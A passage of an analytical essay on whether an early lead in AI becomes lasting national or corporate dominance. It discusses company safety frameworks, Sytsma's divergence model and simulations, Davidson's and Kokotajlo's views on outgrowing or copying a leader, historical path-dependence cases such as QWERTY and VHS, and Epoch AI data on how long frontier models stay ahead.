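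Still, binding rules might well have come without the companies' example. European negotiators agreed on duties for the most powerful models in early December 2023, when Anthropic was the only one of the three to have published a framework. The company policies seem to have influenced the form of the European rules more than whether they were adopted. In California, SB 1047 failed despite the frameworks and the Seoul commitments. SB 53 became law a year later, partly because it required less and relied mainly on disclosure.

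Meanwhile, companies were loosening their own rules. In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself the option of relaxing its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protection. It promised to check first that any such change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and to announce the change publicly. The following month, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that the model had to meet, so that the standard no longer covered some threats from sophisticated insiders.

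Anthropic went further in early 2026, when it dropped its promise not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. It argued that a pause by one company would achieve little if others carried on. Futures Garden's *The AI Race* treats the revision as evidence that thinking in terms of a race can override a company's stated commitments. Competition is part of Anthropic's own explanation, but the company had also learned how hard it is to prove that a model is safe, and it might have rewritten the promise for that reason alone. Later that year, it delayed training its next model even though no fixed rule required it to.

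Safety rules that depend on what rivals do can spread caution or undo it. If every developer expects the others to keep their safeguards, none needs to use the exception that lets it relax its own. If one developer drops its safeguards, a second can cite the first, and a third can cite both. California's SB 53 limits this only partly. It makes it hard for a large developer to have no safety framework, but lets each company decide how strict its framework is. A developer has to follow the framework it has published, but it may weaken that framework as long as it publishes the new version within 30 days and explains the change.

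## When does a temporary lead turn into lasting dominance?

Governments that treat AGI as a prize only one country can win assume that the winner would stay ahead. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, when the industrialising nations pulled away from the rest of the world. But Sytsma points out that Britain's lead in machinery and America's in semiconductors both eroded as rivals copied and invested. He uses his RAND model to explore what would have to be true for a lead in AI to last.

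The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead big enough for its holder to dominate the world completely. Sytsma's decisive economic advantage is a self-widening lead that the follower can't reverse. It can grow from a modest head start, and it doesn't by itself let the leader coerce anyone. A country could also gain a strategic advantage first and an economic one as a result.

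### Three gaps between two economies

Sytsma models a leader and a follower, which can be single countries or blocs of allies. The technology gap, x, compares the quality of their AI. The deployment gap, z, compares how much work AI does in each economy, and the hardware gap, h, compares their chips, data centres and energy supply. Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's, so 0 means the two are equal, 0.69 means the leader's level is twice the follower's, and 4.6 means it is a hundred times as high.

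Three equations give the change in each gap per year:

change in x = φ + λx × x + β × (the smaller of z and h)

change in z = ξ + ρ × x + λz × z − τ × (the amount by which z exceeds h, if any)

change in h = ψ + μ × y + λh × h

The technology gap shrinks or grows by itself at the rate λx, and it also grows as the leader learns from the AI it has deployed. Better technology widens the deployment gap, which shrinks as the follower adopts AI too. If the deployment gap outgrows the hardware gap, a shortage of chips and power limits it. The hardware gap widens when the leader invests some of its extra income and shrinks as the follower builds. φ, ξ and ψ represent the leader's head start, which lasts 3 to 24 months and then fades.

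The income gap, y, equals x + z if investors quickly move capital to where it is most productive, or x + h if hardware is scarce. If investors move capital slowly, income takes longer to reflect the other gaps.

| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| λx | How the technology gap changes by itself | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | How fast the deployment gap fades | −0.36 to −0.09 |
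| λh | How fast the hardware gap fades | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much deployment improves technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology increases deployment | 0 to 1 |
| μ | How much extra income increases hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| τ | How strongly scarce hardware holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |

### Three routes to divergence

If λx is positive, the leader's better technology helps it improve faster than the follower can copy. The technology gap then widens by itself, however small it was at the start. Sytsma calls this an intelligence explosion, even when λx is only slightly positive.

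If λx is negative, the technology gap fades unless something else replenishes it. With ample hardware, a technology gap of 1 can sustain a deployment gap of ρ divided by the rate at which deployment gaps fade. A deployment gap of 1 can likewise sustain a technology gap of β divided by the rate at which technology gaps fade. Multiplying the two gives the loop strength. The gap widens if this is above 1, which is the same as

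βρ > λx × λz

Sytsma calls this route the development flywheel. It can work without self-improving AI, as long as the leader learns from using its systems and uses them more as they improve.

When hardware is scarce, the leader can run only as much AI as its hardware allows, so what it learns depends on its investment. The condition for divergence becomes

βμ > λx × (λh + μ)

The right-hand side is again the rate at which the gaps fade, but this rate is now lower because extra hardware earns income that pays for more hardware. If the hardware gap would otherwise shrink by 15% a year and this income adds back 5%, the gap shrinks by 10% a year. A chip shortage can therefore protect the leader's position, because the leader can afford to buy more chips.

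Sytsma illustrates the model with several sets of parameters. The table applies both conditions to three of them, with the reinforcing side first.

| Example | Ample hardware | Scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Development flywheel | 0.81 against 0.04: diverges | 0.09 against 0.02: diverges |
| Scaling wall | 0.005 against 0.0625: converges | 0.0005 against 0.06: converges |
| Stable gap | 0.08 against 0.0225: diverges | 0.01 against 0.015: converges |

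In the flywheel example, β and ρ are both 0.9, and all three gaps fade by 20% a year. With ample hardware, the technology and deployment gaps would double about every year. But the hardware gap would grow to only about a fifth of the deployment gap, so hardware would soon run short. After that, the leader's investment in hardware would drive the growth of the gaps, which would double only about every four and a half years.

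In the stable-gap example, only a hardware shortage keeps the gap from widening indefinitely. The shortage arises because the deployment gap again outgrows the hardware gap. The remaining gap then takes about 32 years to halve, so an observer who watched for ten years could easily mistake it for permanent dominance.

### Four thousand simulated futures

Nobody knows the true parameters, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with random values from the ranges above. He simulated 20 years and counted how often the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. If the two start with equal incomes, the leader's must grow about 26 percentage points a year faster to reach that ratio.

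| Length of head start | Runs that converge (fast capital, slow capital) | Runs that reach a hundredfold gap (fast capital, slow capital) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20%, 24% | 46%, 39% |
| 6 months | 20%, 22% | 53%, 45% |
| 12 months | 21%, 20% | 57%, 46% |
| 24 months | 22%, 20% | 62%, 58% |

About 20% of runs converge regardless of the length of the head start, because in linear equations like these, the parameters alone determine whether a gap eventually grows or fades. The head start only sets the gap's initial size. However, a longer head start makes a hundredfold gap within 20 years more likely.

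Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96%) had self-improving technology. Another 80 reached it through investment in hardware and only two through the flywheel alone, because growing deployment usually runs into a hardware shortage. The median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years with self-improvement and 14.5 without it.

### Why the shares are not probabilities

Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so 62.5% of the draws are positive. With his other ranges, every run with a positive λx diverges. Of the remaining 37.5%, a little more than half converged. The finding that most simulated futures diverge is therefore largely a result of the range he chose for λx.

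Readers with other beliefs can reweight the counts. About 2,500 runs had a positive λx, and 78% of them reached a hundredfold gap, compared with 5% of the other 1,500 or so.

| Chance that λx is positive | Chance of a hundredfold gap | Hundredfold gaps with self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13% | 61% |
| 30% | 27% | 86% |
| 62.5%, as in the simulations | 51% | 96% |
| 90% | 70% | 99% |

Even these figures use Sytsma's other ranges, including those for β and ρ. He acknowledges that these two parameters have no empirical precedent, and he varied them from no effect to a dominant effect.

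Some runs also count as diverging even though the gap is still small. On average, 28% of runs were diverging but had not reached a hundredfold gap after 20 years, and in those the leader was typically only about 30% richer than the follower. Even if such a gap would become enormous after a century, a government can learn little from it about the next two decades, during which the parameters are likely to change.

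The upper limit for λx has a more technical problem. Sytsma starts from AI software that doubles in efficiency every six months, a logarithmic growth rate of about 1.4 a year. He assumes that automated research would make this growth four times as fast, that half of software progress counts towards the quality of technology, and that a quarter of the speed-up remains as a gap between the rivals. This gives 3 × 1.4 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.53, which he rounds down to 0.5.

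That figure is a steady difference between two growth rates. If the leader's technology starts out twice as good and grows faster by 0.5 a year, it will be about 300 times as good after ten years. If λx is 0.5 instead, the logarithm of the ratio between the two technologies grows exponentially. It doubles every 1.4 years, and each doubling squares the ratio, from 2 to 4, then 16, then 256. After ten years the leader's technology would be more than 10⁴⁴ times as good.

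No real gap could grow forever, but the model has no physical limits, and its parameters stay the same whether the leader is 10% ahead or a thousand times ahead. Sytsma acknowledges that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, fewer runs would diverge, and in those that did, the gap would level off at a large size. Such a gap might still amount to dominance, but the model can't show how large it would be.

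The model also assumes that AI can do any job a person can do. Sytsma derives a version in which AI replaces people imperfectly, and concludes that this would change the speed and size of the divergence without necessarily preventing it. But if AI and people are strong complements, with an elasticity of substitution below 1, human labour limits how much any amount of AI can add to output. The deployment gap could then add only a limited amount to the income gap, and a hundredfold income gap would have to come mostly from better technology or more capital.

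### What the follower can do

Sytsma also simulated the follower trying to stop the leader. In runs that were heading for a hundredfold gap, he changed the parameters once the leader's income reached five times the follower's. Under "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips, technology and supply chains. Under "ecosystem containment", it uses standards, procurement rules and similar measures to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets.

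| Response at a fivefold gap | Hundredfold gaps averted with self-improvement | Hundredfold gaps averted without self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Denial works well without self-improvement because it weakens several links of the loop at once. The leader learns less from deployment, invests less in hardware and suffers more from shortages. With self-improvement, those links matter much less because the technology gap reinforces itself. When strong denial failed to prevent a hundredfold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years with self-improvement, compared with 6.9 years without.

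The contrast partly reflects the size of the intervention Sytsma chose to test. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, so it turns a positive value negative only if that value was below 0.06, which is 12% of the range from 0 to 0.50. Medium and weak denial cover 8% and 4% of the range. The shares of gaps averted are similar, at 11.5%, 6.2% and 3.0% for strong, medium and weak denial. A blockade that lowered λx by 0.3 would presumably avert far more gaps, but nobody has measured how much chip controls affect this parameter.

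The 92.8% figure comes from only about 80 runs. It is also hard to reconcile with Sytsma's definition of a decisive economic advantage, which requires that the gap is growing and that the follower can't reverse it. The simulations test only whether the gap is growing. If the follower can still avert more than nine in ten hundredfold gaps when the leader is five times richer, those leads were not yet decisive.

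Sytsma's main practical conclusion is that acting early works better than acting more strongly later, because feedback compounds. With self-improvement, strong denial prevents about a quarter of hundredfold gaps if it starts early, twice as many as if it starts when the gap is fivefold. Without self-improvement, strong denial works about equally well over a range of early starting points. That makes sense, because the loops in the equations don't get stronger as the gap grows. A measure strong enough to shrink the gap would do so at any size, and starting late mainly leaves less room before the gap reaches a hundredfold.

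Delay could do more harm than the model implies. A much richer leader could buy up suppliers, win over the follower's allies or build weapons that make denial too dangerous to attempt. The model includes no alliances, third countries or military force, and it assumes that the follower controls something the leader needs. American chip controls against China are the opposite case, in which a leader tries to hold back a follower.

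### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

Forethought's Tom Davidson examined how a country could become dominant without conquering others or breaking international norms. After AGI, a country could invest its output in more AI and robots, which would produce more output. If growth accelerates in this way, the largest economy widens its lead, as in the first section's example of America and Britain.

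Because countries trade with each other, the comparison should be between trading blocs. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if it stopped trading with other countries while they traded among themselves, it would be the smaller bloc. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

Suppose one bloc has 60% of output and the other has 40%, and each bloc's growth rate is proportional to its size. By the time the larger bloc has doubled, the smaller one has grown by half, and the split is 67 to 33. After the larger bloc's second doubling the split is 75 to 25, and after the third it is 83 to 17. If the larger bloc had instead started with 49%, its share would have shrunk over time.

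Davidson finds it plausible that AI could raise the United States' share of world output above half. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take America's to about 70%. Multiplying the ratio of American to foreign output by eight, from 1:3 to 8:3, gives 73%. The share itself cannot rise eightfold because it is already about a quarter. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

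But no country makes everything it needs. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to recreate the work of ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips. Davidson imagines that a sudden break might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. A gradual separation would reduce it less. A government might accept a sudden break if its economy could soon double every year, or it could threaten one to negotiate better terms.

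He considers the spread of technology a more serious obstacle. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling their services abroad. An American AI system might teach a German manufacturer to build robots, and those robots would then build more robots in Germany. To keep the technology at home, the American government would have to block very profitable sales by its own companies.

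Davidson thinks the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to block the diffusion of technology. He thinks the most likely case is a bloc of democracies that excludes authoritarian rivals. Members of such a bloc would have a reason to hesitate, since 51% of them could later exclude the other 49%. A small group that had seized power could also make such an effort.

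### How fast can a follower copy?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, disagrees with Davidson about copying. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), he argued from historical analogies that one project could gain such an advantage even if AI improved gradually. He later conceded that the more widely developers share in that progress, the harder it is for any one of them to gain that advantage.

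In the discussion of Forethought's article, one participant argued that people copy technology at human speed. If AI made a country's progress 100 times as fast, a six-month lead would equal 50 years of ordinary progress. Engineers elsewhere would still need months or years to take its products apart and reproduce them. Spying would also become harder once AI systems had replaced the human researchers who might leak secrets.

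Davidson replied that AI would speed up copying too, and that copying a finished product is easier than inventing one. The disagreement turned out to depend on how good the follower's AI is. Suppose human engineers need a year to copy a product, and AI makes the leader's engineers 100 times as fast. If the follower's AI is equally good, its engineers finish the copy in under four days, during which the leader makes a year's worth of ordinary progress. The follower is then no worse off than a copier is today. If the follower's AI makes its engineers only 10 times as fast, they need more than five weeks, and the leader makes ten years' worth of progress in that time.

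Davidson accepted that countries six months behind during a very fast software explosion could be too slow to catch up by copying the leader, but argued that they would get AI of about the same quality once software could improve no further. They could then recover if building robots and factories took many more years. Kokotajlo expects robots and factories to be built so fast that the leader would already control more than half of the useful physical capital by then.

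Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, separates copying from the follower's own research, which Sytsma combines in λx. The follower's progress is

own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

where δ is the fraction of the gap that copying closes each month. Gan sets δ at 0.106, so that a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. At first, 81% of the follower's progress comes from copying. As the gap closes there is less left to copy, so the last part of the journey depends on the follower's own research.

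Gan's rate amounts to about 1.28 a year, more than four times the fastest rate of fading in Sytsma's simulations. If λx were −1.28 in Sytsma's flywheel example, the gap would still widen while hardware was ample (0.81 against 0.26) but would close once hardware became scarce (0.09 against 0.13). In the stable-gap example, the gap would close in both cases.

This comparison is rough because the two models measure capability in different units, and neither rate comes from data on AI rivalry. Gan chose his to match a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Sytsma based his range on studies of how quickly research loses its value. But the comparison shows that changing one poorly known rate is enough to reverse the outcome, even with a strong flywheel.

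### When a closing gap still matters

Diffusion may also close the gap between developers on one measure while the gap widens on another. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that diminishing returns to compute will eventually leave even the biggest spenders with little advantage. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) extends that work and proves that the gap closes on any measure with an upper limit, such as a test score that can't exceed 100%, because the follower eventually approaches the same limit as the leader.

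Many measures have no ceiling. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. Suppose two developers' models both start with a 20% error rate. Better chips and algorithms increase the follower's effective compute tenfold a year, and extra spending raises the leader's growth to thirtyfold a year.

| Years | Follower's errors | Leader's errors | Difference in score | Follower's errors per leader's error |
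|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.8% | 7.0% | 2.8 points | 1.4 |
| 5 | 3.4% | 1.5% | 1.9 points | 2.3 |
| 10 | 0.58% | 0.11% | 0.5 points | 5.4 |

The two AI models become nearly interchangeable for someone who checks every answer, but the leader's advantage keeps growing for someone who wants an AI agent to complete thousands of steps without a mistake. If a measure has no ceiling, the gap closes only if the measure rises more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which increases by the same small amount each time compute is squared. Sytsma's technology gap has no ceiling, so the leader in his model never runs out of useful improvements.

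A follower can also match the best AI of an earlier period while remaining far behind the current best. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models the spread of a single dangerous capability. Once one developer has demonstrated it, the cost of reproducing it falls as hardware and algorithms improve, so export controls delay its spread but may not contain it permanently. The leader could still keep a lasting lead at the frontier if it continues to develop new capabilities.

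How long such a lead lasts may depend mainly on compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) concludes that growth in compute has driven most progress at the frontier, while better algorithms matter more for lowering the cost of existing capabilities. It also finds that companies keep a meaningful part of their efficiency gains to themselves, so know-how may spread more slowly than many people assume. Both findings suggest an advantage for a leader that can keep outspending its rivals.

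*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, however, points out that the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China but had not gained a durable lead in capability. Sytsma would answer that capability is only one of the three gaps he describes. The Chinese company DeepSeek came close to matching the best American models in January 2025 by using compute efficiently, but this did not give China more data centres or increase the use of AI in its economy.

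### From a richer economy to control

Even a huge economic lead might not last once growth slows. Davidson notes that the leader would eventually reach the limits of technology, and the others could then catch up. In his account, the leader could make its lead permanent by claiming resources while it was still ahead. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's energy, so a country that controlled most of the solar system would have an advantage that others could not remove by copying its technology. If countries instead claimed space in proportion to their output, a country with 60% of output would get only 60% of the new resources.

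Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. A company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI might acquire $1 trillion of robots and factories. If these doubled every month for nine months, they would be worth $512 trillion, more than the roughly $400 trillion of productive capital in the rest of the world. He would still bet against this. Suppliers such as ASML could hold out for a large share of the profits or wait for a second AI company to catch up, and the government would have strong reasons to intervene.

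Turning wealth or better AI into military dominance would take further steps. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether AI just one level better than a rival's would be enough. Military strength also depends on large numbers of weapons such as drones, and a country with better software may not be able to manufacture them quickly. To dominate a nuclear power, the leader would also have to overcome that country's deterrent.

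A follower that expected to lose its independence could act while it was still behind economically. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect states in that position to consider sabotage and even physical attacks on the leader's AI projects. A widening gap might therefore end in war or a negotiated settlement well before the leader's economy was a hundred times the follower's.

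## Do early leads last in practice?

A leader may stay ahead for years because its early lead keeps giving it advantages, or because it is better than its rivals for unrelated reasons. Persistence alone therefore doesn't prove that a reinforcing loop is at work.

Suppose two companies compete for first place every year. If company A has better engineers, it might win 90% of the time, regardless of who won the year before. If the companies are equally good but winning helps fund the next attempt, last year's winner might have an 82% chance of winning again. In both cases, the same company wins two years in a row 82% of the time, since 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.

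An accident would show whether A keeps winning because it has better engineers or because each win makes the next more likely. Suppose a fire at A's laboratory lets B win one year. If A has better engineers, it has a 90% chance of winning the next year. If success feeds on itself, A's chance is only 18%, because B now has the advantage.

Historians rarely have a natural experiment, such as a well-timed fire, to test whether early leads last. They look instead for leads that began by accident, leaders that lost their place, and leads that outlasted their original cause.

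### The QWERTY keyboard

Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) made the typewriter keyboard the standard example of an accidental lead. Christopher Latham Sholes rearranged the keys of his machine in the late 1860s and early 1870s, partly to stop the typebars from jamming. Remington bought the manufacturing rights in 1873 and nearly went bankrupt a few years later. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had only about 5,000 machines with QWERTY keyboards.

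Rival machines had no typebars, so they didn't need Sholes's layout. Some used the "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row, DHIATENSOR, had enough letters to write over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of these machines began offering QWERTY as well.

David attributes this to touch typing, which typists developed on Remington machines in the late 1880s. Offices bought keyboards that trained typists could use, and new typists learned the layout that most offices had. Manufacturers adopted the layout typists already knew because they could change a keyboard cheaply, whereas typists could not easily change their habits.

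David compares the process to drawing balls from an urn that starts with one red ball and one blue. Each ball is drawn at random and put back with another of the same colour. If the first draw is red, the next has a two-in-three chance of being red. The share of red balls eventually settles, but it can settle anywhere between 0 and 100%, so an early lead can last without becoming a monopoly. For one colour to take over completely, the more common colour's chance of being drawn has to be greater than its share of the balls. For example, if the odds depend on the square of the number of balls, two reds and one blue give red a four-in-five chance. David thought keyboards had this stronger kind of feedback.

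He also claimed that the industry had settled on the wrong keyboard. His evidence included US Navy experiments from the 1940s, which reportedly found that typists retrained on August Dvorak's rival layout repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse than Dvorak. In *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996), they write that several major libraries had no copy of the Navy study and that they eventually got one from a Dvorak organisation.

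In the study, 14 typists who switched to Dvorak improved from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75%. Another 18 who took extra training on QWERTY started at 29 words a minute and gained 28%. But the investigators measured the Dvorak group's gain from the first test to the last, and the QWERTY group's from the average of the first four tests to that of the last four. Averaging the first four tests was enough to cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half, so a fairer figure for that group would be around 50%.

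The remaining difference might be due to the keyboard or the typists. The Dvorak group had above-average dexterity and had been typing well below its potential. The study gives no such scores for the QWERTY group. Dvorak owned the keyboard's patent, was the Navy's leading expert on time and motion, and, by one account, ran the experiment.

The case against the Navy study does little to weaken David's account of how QWERTY spread. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, used probability theory and electronic searches to test stories about the keyboard's origins, and found strong support for David and Arthur. Kay (2013), in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, concluded that QWERTY and relatives such as the French AZERTY were highly efficient solutions for their own settings. The two findings are compatible, since a layout can suit the typewriters of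 the 1870s and still survive on today's computers only because people already know it.

Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for lock-in to inferior products in laboratory markets in 2009 and found no cases of it, according to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021). But the participants hadn't spent years learning one of the products, so the experiment is a better test of whether buyers can coordinate than of whether typists will retrain on a new keyboard.

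### When is a lasting lead a mistake?

Much of the quarrel comes from using "path dependence" for different things. In 1995, Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, distinguished three degrees, which they illustrated with video recorders:

| Degree | Meaning | Invented history of video recorders |
|---|---|---|
| First | An early choice lasts but does no harm | The formats are equally good, and one wins by chance |
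| Second | The choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known | The losing format would later have improved in ways nobody foresaw |
| Third | People could have known better and could have arranged a better outcome | Most buyers prefer the losing format, but none of them knows that the others do too |

They accept that first- and second-degree path dependence are common, but argue that third-degree path dependence should be rare because anyone who sees the mistake can make money by correcting it.

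The first section's market of identical adopters illustrates their argument. Everyone chose A, although B would have been worth more once enough people had joined. Suppose that someone owns B. The first adopter needs a subsidy of 1 to choose it, and the next four need 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. After that, B attracts adopters with almost no subsidy. The owner spends about 3 in subsidies to win a market in which 100 adopters together gain 395 more than they would from A, and could recover the subsidies many times over by charging later adopters a small fee.

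This remedy requires an owner who knows B's future value and can raise the money before anyone else believes in it. A's owner might also respond with subsidies, although A has less value to offer. Liebowitz and Margolis count keeping the worse technology as efficient if organising a switch would cost more than the switch is worth, which makes clear examples of mistakes scarce almost by definition.

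An early lead can last even when the market hasn't chosen a worse product. If two AI companies are equally good and one wins the market by luck, the winner still has the customers and the power that comes with them.

### Video recorders and nuclear reactors

Sony's early lead in video recorders did not last. It released Betamax in April 1975 and had almost no competition in the American market for nearly two years. The first Betamax cassettes held one hour of video. The rival VHS format used a larger cassette that could hold more tape, and in the summer of 1977 RCA began selling VHS machines that recorded for four hours. Within months VHS was outselling Betamax, and by mid-1979 the ratio was more than two to one. By 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted VHS.

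In Arthur's account, by contrast, VHS and Betamax started at about the same time, and luck helped decide which one won. Liebowitz and Margolis have the better case on the dates. They also point out that *Consumer Reports* judged the VHS picture better in two reviews and the Betamax picture better in one, and found no difference in another.

VHS won in Europe and Japan as well as in the US, which they take as further evidence that buyers preferred it. This adds less than it seems to, because three coin tosses all match a quarter of the time, and the three markets weren't independent, since the same companies competed in all of them.

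Longer recording time explains why VHS overtook Betamax, but network effects may help explain why Betamax then nearly vanished. The two sides kept matching each other's prices and features, and Betamax eventually offered five hours of recording to VHS's eight. That difference seems too small to have reduced Betamax to 12% of the world market by 1983, unless buyers also wanted the format their friends and rental shops used.

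In nuclear power, an early lead came from outside the market. In a 1990 study, the economist Robin Cowan traced the dominance of light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as a coolant, to the US Navy's development of them for submarines. Light water was well ahead when electricity companies wanted reactors, and it was entrenched by the time other designs were ready. Cowan noted that many considered it inferior for power stations.

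Cowan later modelled how this can happen. As Liebowitz and Margolis describe the model, each use of a technology improves it and reduces uncertainty about how good it is. If companies have built 20 reactors of one kind and two of another, a cautious buyer will choose the familiar one, even if the other would be better once 20 had been built. Someone planning for the whole industry would try both for longer.

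Liebowitz and Margolis point out that in such cases nobody can say how good the neglected technology would have become with the same investment, so a claim that the wrong technology won can't be proved or refuted. The reactors are good evidence that an outside event can create a lasting lead, but for that reason they are poor evidence that the market chose badly.

### Towns that outlived their portages

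*Portage and Path Dependence* (Bleakley and Lin, 2012) uses American geography as a cleaner test. Before railways, traders moved most goods by water. Where falls or rapids blocked a river, they had to carry their cargo overland, which is called portage. Markets grew up at these sites, and towns grew around the markets. Richmond, Virginia, began this way at the falls of the James River, where boats from inland tobacco farms met ocean-going ships.

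Canals and railways made portage unnecessary during the nineteenth century. If towns depended only on natural advantages, the portage towns should then have shrunk compared with other places, but they should have survived if people went there because other people were already there.

Early leads lasted among the river towns of the south-eastern United States. A town or city of some size stands at nearly every point where a river crosses the "fall line", the boundary at which rivers drop to the coastal plain. Bleakley and Lin compared these portage sites, where goods had to be carried around the falls, with places in the same river basins that had similar land and climate but no falls. They found that portage sites with more land upstream, and so more trade in the days of river transport, are more densely populated today.

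Only a small part of today's housing dates from the portage era, and that part is smaller in portage towns than elsewhere in the sample. This makes it less likely that durable old houses, rather than feedback, kept people in those towns. Bleakley and Lin found no other single asset that accounted for the pattern, although they couldn't rule out one they had not measured. In *History and the Sizes of Cities*, they later argued that such persistence reflects which of several possible outcomes history led to, not the remaining value of old buildings.

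Evidence from other natural experiments is mixed. Allied bombing destroyed large parts of many Japanese cities, yet Davis and Weinstein found that the cities soon returned to their pre-war population trends. This suggests that something about the locations mattered more than the accumulated people and buildings. Bleakley and Lin suggest that natural advantages may vary more in Japan than in the flat American South. It is also possible that survivors returned to Hiroshima because they expected others to return, and that this expectation survived the bombing.

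Germany's airports fit the portage pattern. After the country was divided, its main air hub moved from Berlin to Frankfurt and stayed there after reunification.

David's mechanism has held up better than his example. Early advantages can outlast their causes by a century when people gain from being in the same place or using the same equipment as others. According to *Path Dependence*, an article in an encyclopedia of economic history, new railways nearly always copied the track width of the lines they connected to, even when their engineers preferred another. This is direct evidence of feedback, because the engineers chose against their own judgement. It is much harder to find well-documented cases in which people didn't switch even though they knew everyone could gain by it.

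Betamax lost its lead when most households had not yet bought a video recorder. Customers of AI companies are in a similar position, because many who have already chosen a provider can switch to another next month.

### How long do AI models stay in front?

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives the longest consistent record of who has led in AI. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped it for about a year after its release in March 2023, and Epoch AI reports that no model has led for as long since. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. After Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, the lead changed hands 17 times, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

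The table lists some of the models that set records, with approximate scores from Epoch AI's data:

| Release | Model | Company | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | 126 |
| December 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | 143 |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 145 |
| April 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | 147 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 153 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 155 |
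| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 161 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 161 |

Some of the 17 changes may be noise. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had beaten GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 to 160, which gave Anthropic its first lead since Claude 3.5 Sonnet two years earlier. GPT-5.5 Pro is now ahead again in Epoch AI's data, by 161.3 to 161.0, although neither model has changed. The uncertainty range around each score is more than ten points wide. At Epoch AI's estimated pace of 14 points a year, a difference of 0.3 points equals about a week of progress.

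GPT-4's year in the lead is the best test of whether a large early lead compounds. OpenAI had the best model, the most popular chatbot and far more revenue than Anthropic, yet Anthropic passed it on the index within a year. That would have been very unlikely if having a better model strongly and directly helped a company build the next one.

The later changes in the lead seem to reflect which company had better engineers more than success feeding on itself. OpenAI regained the lead with o3 16 days after Gemini 2.5 Pro took it, and needed 23 days to regain it from Gemini 3 Pro. Because OpenAI recovered so quickly, its strength must have come from something more durable than being in first place.

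That durable strength could itself come from feedback. OpenAI got its staff, chips and cash partly through earlier successes, and it must have started work on both replacement models long before Google's releases. A feedback loop that takes a year or more to turn revenue into a better model wouldn't show up in lead changes a few weeks apart.

### Did the followers catch up?

According to Epoch AI, American developers have built every model at the frontier of the index since 2023, if London-based Google DeepMind counts as American. The best Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The gap was still close to that average in May 2026, when Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max scored 153.2, a level Gemini 3 Pro had reached six months earlier.

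Open-weight models are closer behind. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 they have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months, compared with about three in an October 2025 estimate, but the increase is too small to count as a trend. The size of the lag also depends on the measure. The average difference in score was 8 points, and gaining 8 points would take nearly seven months at a rate of 14 points a year.

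A lag that stays constant in months grows in capability when progress speeds up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the frontier's pace rose by 90% in April 2024. A seven-month lag equaled about 4 points at the old pace and equals about 8 at the new one. If each point corresponds to 15% more effective compute, as in Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, the follower used to need 1.8 times its effective compute to catch up and now needs 3.1 times. The accelerating race in the first section followed the same pattern.

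This widening isn't evidence that the leaders' advantage is self-reinforcing. To stay seven months behind a frontier that moves almost twice as fast as before, the followers had to speed up as much as the leaders did. Something raised the pace for everyone, and Epoch AI points to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, which spread quickly.

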